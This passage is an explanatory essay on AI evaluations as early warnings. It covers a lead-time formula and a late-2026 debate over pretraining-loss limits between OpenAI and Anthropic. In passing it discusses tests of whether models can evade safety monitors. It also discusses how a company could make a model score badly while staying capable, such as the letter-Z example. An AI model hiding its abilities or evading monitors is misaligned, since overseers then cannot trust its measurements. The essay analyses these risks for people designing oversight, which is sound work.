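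The formula leaves out a lot, including any warning people would have had without the test. If they would have noticed the danger four months ahead anyway, the test adds only two months of warning, and at p = 0.5 the gain falls to zero. A model's general ability might have given them that earlier warning, since Ren and colleagues found that models with greater general ability also tended to have more knowledge useful for biological weapons. An uplift trial would probably add more warning, because general ability is a weaker guide to what a novice can do with a model's help.

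It also assumes that the test is right. If a test misses a danger, people may stop preparing. A 20 percent chance of losing three months of work this way would add 0.6 months to the expected loss. False alarms do damage more slowly, by making people less likely to act next time.

The formula also treats all months as equal, but six months is plenty of time to fix a safeguard and may be too little to pass a law. It treats acting as a single yes-or-no event, although a government's response could range from a press release to a ban. The value of a also depends on who is ahead. A leading company with better private tests may gain nothing from a public one, while a smaller rival gains a ready-made target.

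Even so, the formula suggests that raising the chance of action, p, may help more than reducing the acceleration, a, which is the subject of much of the argument about public testing. In the original example, removing the acceleration entirely adds one month, while raising p from 10 to 50 percent adds 2.4 months.

### Measuring in order to slow down

In late 2026 the chief scientists of two leading companies suggested ways to raise p by tying measurements to limits on development. Their debate is about the loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a language model learns by predicting text. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), where the probability is the chance the model gave to the text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gives the right continuation a 25 percent chance has a loss of 1.39. Raising e to the power of the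 loss gives the perplexity, here 4, which speech researchers used in the 1980s to describe how hard a grammar made their task.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same withheld sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The release gave outsiders a clear warning without giving developers a new task to train on. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would now have a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

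Pachocki proposed that companies commit to common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and supported shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining.

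OpenAI's models show the problem. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures, which pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
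| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes two further objections from Anthropic's reply. The limit would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

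According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measurements: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the numbers, including those for unreleased models. The plan fits with the legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which would include embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Anthropic has also begun to publish some of its own figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

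This is a better design for a warning than a leaderboard, because the score would lead to a decision. It also reverses the incentive that the older tests relied on. A company whose next training run depends on staying under a limit wants its model to look weak, whereas contestants in DARPA's speech tests wanted the best score they could get, so a good result was believable if nobody had cheated.

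Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a capable model could score badly. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it assigns zero probability to some correct continuations, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but catching subtler ones might require people who can read the company's training code and try to draw out hidden abilities through further training. The auditors would then be trying to get the highest score they could from a model whose owner preferred a low one.

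Larsen and colleagues also worry that, during the wait, companies could accumulate better training methods that they aren't allowed to use. Someone could steal those methods, or a company could abandon the limit and catch up very quickly. In terms of the formula, some of the months gained now would then be lost later. Larsen and colleagues still think that even a simple limit on loss would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party enforced it, though Pachocki's proposal did not name one.

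According to Faisal, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November because of concerns about AI improving itself. The company chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time.
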